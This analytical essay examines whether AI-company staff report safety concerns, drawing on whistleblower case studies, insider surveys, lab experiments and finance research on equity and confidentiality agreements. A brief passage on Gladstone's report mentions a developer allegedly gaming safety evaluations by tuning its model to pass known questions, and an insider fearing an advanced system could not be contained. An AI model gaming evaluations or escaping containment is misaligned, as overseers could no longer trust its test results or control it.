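Insiders who speak anonymously may still be identified. In one of the 16 cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. It could search the company's messages, emails and documents, compare them with a news article and identify which employees had seen the information. Disclosing a fact that only five people know is therefore dangerous even without a name attached, and the most useful evidence of a concealed test result is often known to only a few people.

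### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

AI cases are too few and too disputed to show how often insiders suffer for speaking. Beri and Baker's 30 cases give a broader view. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, looking for 58 pieces of information in interviews, news reports and academic work. They often could not find an answer, so they give many results as ranges.

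| Finding | Confirmed cases | Most cases possible | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 17 | 20 | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 13 | 17 | 43–57% |
| Had moral motives | 26 | 30 | 87–100% |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | 13 | 25 | 43–83% |

The low end of each range counts only confirmed cases, and the high end also includes every unclear case. The range for fear of retaliation is wide because Beri and Baker could not tell whether 12 of the people had felt it.

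These ranges do not include the uncertainty from studying only 30 people. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the retaliation rate would extend down to about 39 per cent if 17 of them had suffered retaliation, and up to about 81 per cent if 20 had.

Harassment was the most common form of retaliation. Between 20 and 30 per cent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. But speaking out made little difference to the careers of between 23 and 40 per cent, and between 17 and 30 per cent ended up better off.

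Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation and half went straight to someone outside, which suggests that AIWI's pattern of trying internal channels first is common but far from universal. By their last report, at least 25 had gone outside. At least 23 reported while they still worked for the organisation, whereas nearly all the named signatories of the Right to Warn letter had already left their companies.

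Only four of the 30 are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had both leaked US government secrets, later lost it.

The finding on moral motives needs some care because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so most had little chance to show whether money would have motivated them. Beri and Baker do cite a separate study of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers who could win large rewards and still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. Half of them also reported health problems caused by stress, which an employer's promise not to retaliate may do little to prevent.

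### Why famous cases mislead

Retaliation can make a case famous, because reporters are more likely to write about a whistleblower who loses a job than about one whose manager fixes the problem. Famous cases can therefore greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose that 1,000 insiders report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation, a rate of 20 per cent. If 6 per cent of the cases with retaliation become famous, but only 1 per cent of the rest, there will be 12 famous cases with retaliation and 8 without. The rate among those 20 cases would be 60 per cent, close to what Beri and Baker found. These figures are invented, but they show that the rate among famous whistleblowers could be about 60 per cent even if the overall rate were much lower.

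Known cases could also understate retaliation, because some employers may retaliate so early and so effectively that the insider gives up and nobody hears of the case. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, although many of these people had failed several times first.

Because all 30 spoke, the sample also cannot show what keeps people silent. To learn whether fear stops people from speaking, a researcher would have to compare the whistleblowers with colleagues who knew the same facts and said nothing. Beri and Baker collected some information about such colleagues and used it to judge the whistleblowers' motives, but it was too limited and imprecise to publish.

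AI companies also differ from the organisations in the sample. The cases end in 2020, and 43 per cent of them involved governments. The most common field was intelligence, where a leak can be a serious crime. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, roughly seven times as many as Anthropic. Managers at a smaller company may find it easier to work out who spoke.

### Whether dismissals deter and publicity protects

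Korbak and colleagues write that communications about their firing have left former coworkers afraid to speak. In a post quoted by NPR, Wang told those still at OpenAI that "you could be next, without being told why". The three may well have heard about this fear directly from friends at the company. But they are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a count of reports or a survey of OpenAI's staff comparing the periods before and after 1 October.

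If the firings led the engineer to raise her estimate of the chance of retaliation from 0.3 to 0.5, her threshold would rise from $1.7 million to $2.7 million.

Publicity could have the opposite effect by making action more likely. If attention from journalists and Congress persuaded her that a report had a 0.4 chance of leading to action instead of 0.2, her threshold would fall to $1.45 million, lower than before the firings. A public scandal can therefore frighten insiders and still make them more willing to report, but only if they believe that somebody will act. They may also stay afraid long after the attention has faded.

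Fame may also give a whistleblower some protection. Beri and Baker suggest that some people avoid anonymity for this reason, since an employer that punishes a well-known critic does so publicly. Their data cannot confirm this because, although most of the whistleblowers they studied became famous and most suffered retaliation, the retaliation may have come before the fame.

Speaking as a large group can also protect employees. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and a company can hardly fire hundreds of people for an opinion it shares. The signatories disclosed no secrets, though, and an engineer who is one of four people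 to know about a failed test would be much easier to single out.

How much the October firings deter others may depend on how well OpenAI explains them. If it told staff that the offence was, say, discussing model designs over disappearing messages, they could avoid doing that and still answer an auditor's questions frankly. As long as they do not know which disclosures are forbidden, the cautious choice is to say less to everyone outside the company, including the auditors OpenAI has promised to let in.

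## What surveys and experiments show

Researchers lack figures on how the October firings affected reporting at OpenAI, but they can ask people at AI companies what discourages them from disclosing information, or study how people elsewhere behave when their incentives change.

Most surveys of AI researchers cover topics other than whether they would share information with auditors or regulators. In 2022, for example, the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers, and the typical respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe (Fortune, 2026). This result shows how worried researchers were, but not whether the worried ones would talk to an auditor.

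### AIWI's first survey of AI staff

AIWI has asked insiders more directly. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave interim results in August 2025 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. By then AIWI had interviewed about 170 AI governance researchers, along with some insiders. It first sent out its survey through its own network, with a separate link for each company, then opened it to anyone working at a frontier developer. It collected no names or contact details.

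| Subject | What respondents answered |
|---|---|
| Judging whether something they see is a serious risk | About half had little confidence that they could |
| Whether the government would understand a report or act on it | None were confident |
| Organisations that support whistleblowers | More than 90 per cent could not name one |
| Their company's reporting policy | 55 per cent worked at a company that claims to have one but did not know it existed |
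| Training on how to report | The vast majority had none |
| Whether companies should publish their policies | All said yes |

The second row relates to p, the engineer's estimate of the chance that her report will lead to action. Respondents strongly favoured a single official place to report to. One said they would not approach the government without knowing the right person or agency to contact.

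The first row covers uncertainty about whether a problem is serious, which the earlier calculation left out. An engineer who cannot tell whether a failed test is serious does not know what a fix is worth, so she may wait for better evidence. Koch said that a senior member of one company's safety staff rated this uncertainty as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. He thought junior staff might work on more concrete problems, but added that the difference could be due to chance, since the sample was small.

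Some of the written answers concern retaliation. AIWI quotes one respondent who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took a course on internal whistleblowing. If so, an employee could reveal that she was thinking of reporting just by trying to learn how. Koch said several of the quotations were rephrased, so the exact words may be AIWI's.

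### How far to trust the answers

When he presented these figures, Koch did not say how many people had answered, and their precision depends heavily on that number. If 11 out of 20 people did not know about their company's policy, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 34 to 74 per cent, compared with 48 to 62 per cent for 110 out of 200.

Those intervals assume a random sample, which AIWI did not have. People chose whether to answer, and many heard about the survey through an organisation that campaigns for whistleblowers. If 30 per cent of a company's staff distrusted its reporting channels and were four times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up 63 per cent of the respondents. A larger sample recruited the same way would be just as unrepresentative.

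Selection can distort different answers in different directions. People in AIWI's network have probably thought about whistleblowing more than their colleagues. If most of them cannot name an organisation that would help them, the average engineer probably can't either, so the results on awareness may understate the problem. The results on distrust are more likely to overstate how common it is. The unanimous support for publishing policies is the least informative result, because AIWI was campaigning for that.

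The most frightened employees may also have skipped the survey, especially at the company that sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over that campaign. Some survey methods hide each person's answer even from the researcher. This could reassure people who respond, but it would not reach those who never open the link.

### The survey with Coventry University

AIWI has since developed what appears to be a separate survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI says the survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how they judge a concern and which channels they would use. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be out yet.

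To keep out impostors, AIWI uses recruitment links that partly indicate who is answering and asks trivial questions that only someone at these companies should be able to answer. It also checks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the form. These checks seem inconsistent with the promise at the top of the page that the survey collects no metadata. A security-minded engineer might notice this and decide not to complete the survey.

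Every question in AIWI's survey is optional, including the one asking for the employer's name. AIWI also says it will not rank companies, so staff have less reason to flatter their own. This should make the answers franker, but it will leave regulators without a comparison between, say, Anthropic and xAI. The survey will still depend on volunteers, because the companies hold the staff lists that AIWI would need to draw a random sample.

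### The "anonymous survey" of 2024

Gantt wrote on the labour-law blog OnLabor that an anonymous 2024 survey showed many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and other leading developers were worried about their employers' approach. This description closely fits a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm. But Gladstone gathered its evidence from AI companies through conversations rather than a poll.

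Gladstone spent 13 months on the work and spoke to more than 200 people. According to the *AI Action Plan* (2024), they included "formal and informal contacts" at frontier developers, as well as people from the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations and the security field, so not all of them were AI company staff. Gladstone published extracts from some of the staff's comments without naming them or their companies.

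Perrigo (2024) describes several of these concerns in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. One person thought their company took a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the advanced system it expected to build. A person described as having direct knowledge of one developer's practices believed it was gaming its safety evaluations by adjusting the model to pass questions the developer knew in advance.

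An auditor would want to know which company the accusation concerned. The person made it to a government contractor but stayed anonymous, so readers cannot check it or act on it. Gladstone may have learned things that these people would not have put in a questionnaire, but it cannot show how many of their colleagues agreed.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, reported that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. This reason for silence has little to do with money, and it need not come from selfishness or fear. An engineer may believe, perhaps correctly, that she can prevent more harm by keeping her influence. But she could use the same reasoning to stay silent after every later failed test.

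### Who signs their name

In July 2026, frontier AI staff signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow AI development. Each signatory could give a name or stay anonymous, so the letter provides evidence of actual behaviour rather than the stated intentions that surveys record. The list as it stood on 28 July, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24 per cent) were anonymous.

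Signing was about as safe as speaking up at an AI company can be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Almost a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names. Nearly half of the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter, which criticised AI companies instead of agreeing with them, also withheld theirs.

People have other reasons to keep their names off a public list. Some dislike publicity, and some may worry about online harassment or a future employer. The list also leaves out everyone who decided not to sign, whether from fear or disagreement. The list is weak evidence of fear of retaliation, but it suggests that a chief executive's approval is not enough to make everyone comfortable speaking under their own name.

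### Rewards, duties, liabilities and protections

Researchers have to vary incentives to learn what would change AI staff's behaviour, because surveys of staff cannot show this. Most such experiments so far have involved people outside AI.

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, compared four legal tools: payments for reporting, penalties for staying silent, a duty to report, and protection from retaliation. They ran a series of experimental surveys with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. In such surveys, people read about wrongdoing at an imaginary workplace under a randomly assigned legal rule and say what they would do. Because the rules are assigned at random, they explain any large difference in the answers.

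The best way to encourage reporting depended on how people felt about the wrongdoing. People needed a large reward to report wrongdoing that didn't offend them morally, but when it did, money added little and could even make them less willing to report. People also tended to think that money would influence others more than themselves, which is a reason for caution when an engineer says that equity doesn't influence her but probably influences her colleagues.

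For AI companies, this would mean that the right incentive depends on what is being withheld. A model that helps with a biological weapon would probably trouble most engineers enough that a duty to report and protection from retaliation could be sufficient. A test report that names the wrong version of a model sounds like a clerical error, even if it hides the same danger. Engineers may feel little moral pressure to disclose it, so a clear duty or a large reward would matter more.

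A reward can backfire because it changes what a report means. An engineer who would have acted on principle may feel that she is selling out her colleagues, or fear that others will see it that way. Economists call this crowding out. The earlier calculation can include it. If the regulator pays a reward R whenever it acts on her report, she reports if

V > dE + qL/p − R

A reward of $50,000 lowers the threshold from $1.7 million to $1.65 million. If the offer also reduces V, the value she puts on reporting, by $100,000, she becomes less likely to report. A reward of $2 million would bring the threshold below zero, so she would report even if she did not care about the problem at all. That offer would make her less likely to report only if it lowered V by more than $2 million. A small reward is therefore much more likely to backfire than a large one.

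### A laboratory test of crowding out

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested rewards in a laboratory experiment where participants could gain or lose real money. The experiment recreated a firm that could profit by breaking the law at the public's expense, with employees who could expose it. The researchers varied whether whistleblowers received a financial reward. They also varied whether people expected others to approve or disapprove of their actions, to see whether money would weaken the influence of social judgment.

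In Butler and colleagues' experiment, rewards made whistleblowing significantly more likely and did not substantially crowd out the motives that came from social judgment. This conflicts with part of what Feldman and Lobel found, though the two experiments measured different things. Feldman and Lobel's respondents predicted what they would do in an imaginary case, and people may like to say that money would put them off. Butler and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to blow the whistle. But an anonymous laboratory lacks the colleagues, friendships and years of shared work that could make taking money feel like a betrayal.

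In the laboratory, social judgment encouraged whistleblowing when the public was more aware of the harm the fraud caused, and discouraged it when the public was less aware. Anyone can understand the harm when a robotaxi drags a pedestrian, but few people outside the field could say why it matters that a model failed a safety test on an internal server. If the laboratory result carries over, an engineer who reports the failed test should expect less public sympathy than someone who exposes a visible injury, and the prospect of public attention may deter her.

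If rewards did crowd out moral motives, the effect would matter a great deal in AI, since so many known whistleblowers had moral reasons. But some of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers seem to have acted partly from conscience and partly from a grudge, and such people may have no purely moral motive for a reward to weaken.

### Groups that share a reward

Experiments with dice offer some support for Homewood and colleagues' suspicion that shared rewards, such as equity, encourage staff to cover for one another.

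Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, put people in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second saw the report, then rolled a die and reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. Otherwise, neither received anything. The pairs reported a match about four times in five, while honest reporting would produce a match one time in six.

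The pairs reported about 50% more matches than people who played both parts alone. They lied less brazenly when Weisel and Shalvi changed the payments so that the two players gained unequally. Sharing the gain seems to have made lying easier, perhaps because each player could see lying as helping a partner.

A second experiment points to a different cause, group discussion. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), Kocher, Schudy and Spantig had people report a die roll alone and then in a group that could chat first. People lied much more in groups, but the increase was about the same whether or not one member's lie earned money for the others. It came mainly from the chat, where people made more arguments for lying than for honesty and came to see lying as more normal.

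If shared gains cause the dishonesty, an AI company could reduce it by paying its safety staff a salary without equity. If conversation causes it, that would help little, because safety staff would still sit in the same meetings and hear colleagues explain why a failed test was probably a fluke. In that case, an auditor would do better to interview people separately, before they have agreed on a story.

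Neither experiment is much like an AI company. The players could lie without losing anything or risking prison, and the money they gained came only from a research budget. They also had to actively lie, whereas an engineer only has to say nothing, which most people find easier. But each player's lie had a large effect on the group's earnings, while one engineer among 5,300 usually has a tiny effect on the share price, so she may hardly think about the shared reward. The reward would matter more to a small team whose test result could delay a release.

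### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nathan Labenz's account, if accurate, gives outside testers some reason to fear losing access to a developer's models. Labenz, who hosts the podcast on which Koch appeared, helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022. He thought the safety work was poor and told a board member so. OpenAI then removed him from the programme because he had discussed the model with outsiders, which he admits doing.

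Labenz had also begun working with METR, which was testing the same model. By his account, OpenAI told him that when deciding whether to renew METR's access, it would consider whether the people METR worked with could be trusted. He took this as a threat. His account is one-sided, and he has since praised OpenAI for testing its models much more thoroughly. He also came to think that OpenAI had better safeguards in 2022 than it would tell him about, and that its secrecy had made it look worse than it was.

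*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an emissions audit every year. Normally, the plant chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and pays it. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants and worked with the state's regulator to change these rules for them.

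For the plants under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Their reports showed only 7 per cent of plants exceeding the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent.

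Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest average change, with the largest reductions at the plants that had polluted most. The pollution limits were no stricter than before, and the plants cut their emissions because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

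This is the strongest evidence available on how to pay AI auditors, because the auditors were professionals doing the ordinary work their livelihoods depended on, and the rules they worked under were assigned at random. The result also fits Tirole's model of collusion, with next year's contract as the hidden favour.

Illinois has adopted only part of this design. Its law forbids developers from tying an auditor's fee to the audit's result, but a developer will still choose its auditor and can choose another one the following year. In Gujarat, an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client, so a plant could get a good report without a written bargain.

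The plants received random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment could not cleanly separate their effects. An AI regulator that copied only central payment might see much less improvement. Repeat checks would probably be the hardest part to copy. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar reading, but an AI model may have changed by then, its answers vary from run to run, and the second tester would need the same privileged access as the first. Random assignment would also be difficult because specialist testers are scarce, and a developer might reasonably object to a tester without the right security clearance or expertise.

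Auditors in Gujarat could find out what was in a plant's smoke without relying on its staff. Paying AI testers from a neutral fund would give them less reason to hide a failed test, but engineers at the AI company would have no more reason than before to mention one.

### What people say they would do and what they do

People are poor judges of how they would behave under pressure. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012), an experimenter asked 149 students to write a statement encouraging friends to join a study of sensory deprivation, and made clear that the study could do serious harm. The students could refuse, or report the study to an ethics committee by putting a form in a box. About 9 per cent reported it, whereas about 65 per cent of a separate group, who only heard the situation described, predicted that they would.

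The students had no salary, shares or visa at risk, and they would probably never meet the experimenter again. An AI engineer has much more to lose, so her prediction that she would report a dangerous test result deserves at least as much doubt. Feldman and Lobel's respondents may also have overstated their willingness to report. The study's comparisons between legal rules may still hold if everyone exaggerates by about the same amount, but the share of respondents who say they would report is a poor guide to how many actually would.

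The gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do matters less for AIWI's survey. It asked whether people currently know about their company's reporting policy, and they have little reason to get that wrong. Its findings on awareness are therefore more reliable than predictions about speaking up would be, even though the sample was not random.

The laboratory experiments avoid the problem of prediction but involve small sums. A player in the dice game could gain €6 by lying, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked about 85 per cent of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Larger sums might strengthen the same response, or they might change it, because a person who would lie for €6 in a game may think very differently about concealing something that could kill people. The experiments can support the claim that shared gains and group discussion tend to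 increase dishonesty, but they do not show how much equity it takes to keep an engineer silent.

An AI company could run a more realistic test on its own staff without risking anyone's career. It could send a randomly chosen half of its teams a plain notice explaining how to report a concern to a regulator and what the law protects, then compare the number of reports from each half over the following year. It would also have to publish the counts, which none of the six developers that AIWI tracks has yet done.

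## Statistics from finance and other industries

AI developers do not publish counts of the concerns their staff report, and AI safety laws are too new to have produced many proven violations. Researchers therefore cannot compare AI companies that hid problems with those that had none to hide. They can make this comparison in finance, where decades of shareholder lawsuits and regulators' cases show which companies were accused of misreporting, when it began and how it was discovered. Workplace safety and government contracting have similar records. Studies of these fields cover thousands of people who had real jobs to lose, unlike participants in laboratory games.

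### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had revealed each one. Employees revealed 19 per cent, industry regulators 16 per cent, auditors and the media 14 per cent each, and the SEC 6 per cent. People whose job was to look for fraud found 35 per cent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards. The increase is encouraging for laws that require AI audits, although the scandals that led to the Act may have made auditors more careful anyway.

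These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed, so they do not show how often an employee who knows of a fraud reports it.

Business Ethics (2010) quotes the three economists' conclusion that employees "seem to lose" from whistleblowing, except those who could bring a qui tam suit. In such a suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered.

Accounting fraud tends to leave traces outside the company that a journalist or regulator can follow, such as unpaid suppliers or profits that never turn into cash. A failed test on an internal AI model leaves almost no such traces, so employees may account for a larger share of discoveries at AI companies than they do in fraud cases.

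### Stock options at companies that misreported

Finance researchers have also looked for the bought silence that Friebel and Guriev's model predicts. They have mostly studied stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price. If that price is $10 and the shares trade at $12, an option is worth $2 if used now. A 10 per cent fall in the share price, to $10.80, cuts that value by 60 per cent, to 80 cents. If the engineer's $2 million of equity were in options like these, her reporting threshold would rise from $1.7 million to $2.7 million.

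*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined 784 class actions that shareholders brought against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. It found that companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff while misreporting, and that misreporting companies with larger grants were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Posner (2016) gives the main figures.

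| Companies and period | Average options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with a whistleblower, during the violation | 1.37% |
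| Misreporting companies without a whistleblower, during the violation | 2.44% |

The options that staff already held followed the same pattern, covering 3.47 per cent of the shares at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14 per cent at those without.

Much of the gap between misreporting and control companies seems to have existed before the misreporting began. Option grants rose by 0.32 percentage points when the violation began, but the gap with the control companies during the violation was 0.87 points. Companies that later misreported may simply have been ones that give staff a lot of options. The last two rows are also not fully consistent with the second, because the average for all misreporting companies cannot be higher than the averages for both subgroups, so the comparisons must rest on somewhat different sets of cases.

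The data cannot show what managers intended. Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal worked, said in a press release that companies often give staff stock options "to discourage them" from publicly reporting violations. But in the study itself, according to Posner, Call and colleagues called their evidence "circumstantial" and acknowledged that they could not observe why employees did or did not speak. In a reply in the same journal, Sloan (2016) found the evidence intriguing but "puzzling in several respects", and wanted further research to rule out other explanations and clarify employees' motives.

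### Bought silence or ordinary pay

Companies have other reasons to grant options, and some of these would produce the same figures. *Market Valuation and Employee Stock Options* argues that companies can use options to sell overvalued shares to their staff, and predicts larger grants when the market values a company highly. A company that exaggerates its earnings usually has an overvalued share price, so it might grant more options even if no employee suspected anything. A study Bergman co-wrote for the National Bureau of Economic Research found that companies favour options when employees are likely to be too optimistic about the shares, as employees who believed false results would be. A shortage of cash might also lead a company both to pay people in options and to misreport its results.

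Grants fell after a violation became public, but this could be because the company no longer had any silence to buy or because its shares were no longer overvalued.

Company-wide totals cannot separate these explanations, but data on which employees received the extra options could help. If managers were buying silence, the extra options should have gone mainly to people who could discover the false figures, such as accounting staff. If managers were selling overvalued shares, warehouse staff should have received more too.

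Researchers could also look for a change, such as a new tax rule, that made options more expensive for some companies to grant but not for others. If whistleblowing then rose at the affected companies, that would show options had been keeping people quiet, whether or not anyone meant them to. That effect matters more than the motive to an auditor who depends on candid staff. Proof of intent would probably have to come from internal messages.

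In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that options may encourage staff to help mislead investors as well as to keep quiet about it. When ordinary employees received more options, companies did more "real" earnings management, which means changing how the business runs to improve the reported figures, for example by overproducing goods or giving customers excessively generous credit. The researchers found no such link with changes in accounting judgements, which are further from most employees' work. They tested whether cash shortages or overvalued shares could explain their result, and neither did. This makes those explanations somewhat less likely for Call and colleagues' findings too, but does not rule them out, because the two studies measured different behaviour.

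CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* reports that the link between the two was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker where boards were more independent. In a small company, each person's work has more effect on the share price, and colleagues can monitor one another more easily. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to real earnings management would be a team choosing easier tests, though every result it reported could be true.

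AI staff also receive much of their pay as equity, which makes the options research more relevant to them than to civil servants, for example. But employees who hold shares instead of options lose only in proportion to a fall in price. In Call and colleagues' sample, disclosing the truth also usually threatened the share price directly. News of a failed safety test might affect an AI company's share price only if a regulator delayed a release, or not at all.

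### When losing a job costs less

These figures are hard to interpret because companies choose how many options to grant. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) avoided this problem by studying unemployment benefits, whose level employers do not choose. They used large increases in these benefits in the United States to test whether employees report more when dismissal would cost them less.

Simply comparing employers with many complaints to employers with few would be misleading, since a workplace may have few complaints because it is safe or because everyone is afraid. An increase in unemployment benefits doesn't make machines more dangerous or managers kinder, but it reduces L, the loss from retaliation in the engineer's calculation. If complaints rise only where benefits have gone up, the smaller loss from losing a job is a plausible cause.

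After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the regulator about workplace safety. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely, as judged by poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring. This pattern helps rule out other causes. A recession, for instance, might lead a government to raise benefits and employers to neglect safety, but there is no obvious reason it would increase complaints mainly at companies likely to retaliate.

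Of the studies covered here, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's gives the most direct support to the theory that people weigh how much retaliation would hurt them. But Dungan, Young and Waytz analysed survey answers from more than 42,000 US federal employees and found that moral concerns predicted whistleblowing better than fear of reprisal did, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*. Both findings can be true, since conscience may explain much of why one colleague reports and another doesn't, while losing less money if fired still makes each of them a little more willing to speak. The survey also shows only which attitudes went together with reporting, whereas Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied what happened when the financial cost of losing a job changed.

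Unemployment benefits would replace very little of an AI engineer's pay and none of the equity. The finding better supports other ways of reducing the loss, such as protecting vested shares or paying a dismissed employee's salary while a court hears the case. Workplace safety complaints are also easier to check than many AI reports, because an inspector can visit the factory and compare conditions there with an existing rule.

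### Laws that narrowed confidentiality agreements

Legal changes in California, New Jersey and Illinois provided a test of whether confidentiality agreements keep people quiet. In 2019 and early 2020, after the #MeToo movement exposed how employers had used such agreements to hide sexual harassment, the three states stopped employers from using them to conceal certain kinds of misconduct, while still allowing agreements that protect trade secrets.

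- California's law took effect on 1 January 2019. It covered unlawful acts in the workplace and applied to existing agreements as well as new ones.
- New Jersey's followed on 18 March 2019 and covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.
- Illinois's law, in force from 1 January 2020, covered unlawful employment practices but only in new agreements that the employer imposed as a condition of the job.

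Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied millions of reviews that workers had written about their employers on the website Glassdoor between January 2015 and June 2021. The three states had passed other laws against harassment at about the same time, so a plain comparison with the rest of the country could have mixed up their effects. Sockin and colleagues therefore compared industries as well. In construction, 41 per cent of workers had signed a confidentiality agreement, against 70 per cent in professional and technical services. A law that narrows these agreements should matter more in the industries that use them more. The estimate is a difference between differences:

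effect = (change in high-use industries − change in low-use industries) in the three states − the same difference in other states

For an industry with average use (about 60 per cent of workers), ratings fell by 0.16 stars on a five-star scale, or roughly 5 per cent. The part of the review listing an employer's faults grew about 8 per cent longer, while the part listing its good points did not change. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 per cent, from a low base of about 2 in every 100 reviews. Workers who left poor reviews also became 23 per cent less likely to hide their job title, which suggests they were less afraid. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports similar results from the version published this year, with ratings down by about 6 per cent.

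Some of the laws' effects may have come from publicity rather than their text. News coverage of confidentiality agreements peaked just before the laws took effect. When Sockin and colleagues allowed for two years of earlier coverage, the estimated effect on ratings shrank by 20 per cent and the effect on hidden job titles by 27 per cent. A law that gets little coverage might therefore do less for AI staff, many of whom do not know even their own company's reporting policy, according to AIWI's survey.

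Sockin and colleagues found weaker evidence on complaints to regulators than on Glassdoor reviews. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26 per cent, but they could not compare charges across industries, and charges from women had already risen the year before. They estimated that safety inspections prompted by complaints rose by 43 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The Covid-19 pandemic had also given workers new safety problems to report. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang did find a statistically significant increase in inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

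In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited non-disclosure agreements. If that is right, complaints rose because people were more willing to speak, not because workplaces had become worse. Employers may have fixed problems because they could no longer count on workers to stay silent.

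Workers also told journalists more. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) counted newspaper and business-press articles from 2018 to 2021 about companies based in the three states and elsewhere. Articles about the affected companies increased, and more of them cited employees or anonymous sources. The increase came from negative news about subjects such as legal trouble. The amount of financial news, which the laws did not free anyone to discuss, did not change.

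Telling workers that they may discuss harassment did not lead them to reveal everything else. This matters for AI because a failed safety test often breaks no law, and the company can plausibly call the details a trade secret, so a law limited to unlawful conduct might not free an engineer to mention the test. OpenAI used its exit agreements for years after California's law took effect. That law applied to agreements that people signed to get or keep a job, a raise or a bonus.

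Holstead and colleagues also found that the increase came mainly from companies with large workforces and companies the press already followed closely. Frontier developers get plenty of press attention, but so few people may know about a particular test that the engineer could be identified.

### Rewards for reporting fraud

People who bring qui tam suits under the False Claims Act can keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Critics fear that these rewards attract baseless claims and tempt employees to bypass their own company. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested both concerns using more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012.

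Dey and colleagues used three decisions by federal appeals courts that made whistleblowing more lucrative, for example by increasing the damages a case could bring. Each decision bound only the lower courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare that region before and after the decision with regions where nothing had changed. Three randomly selected judges heard each case, so the larger rewards were not a response to fraud already rising in the region.

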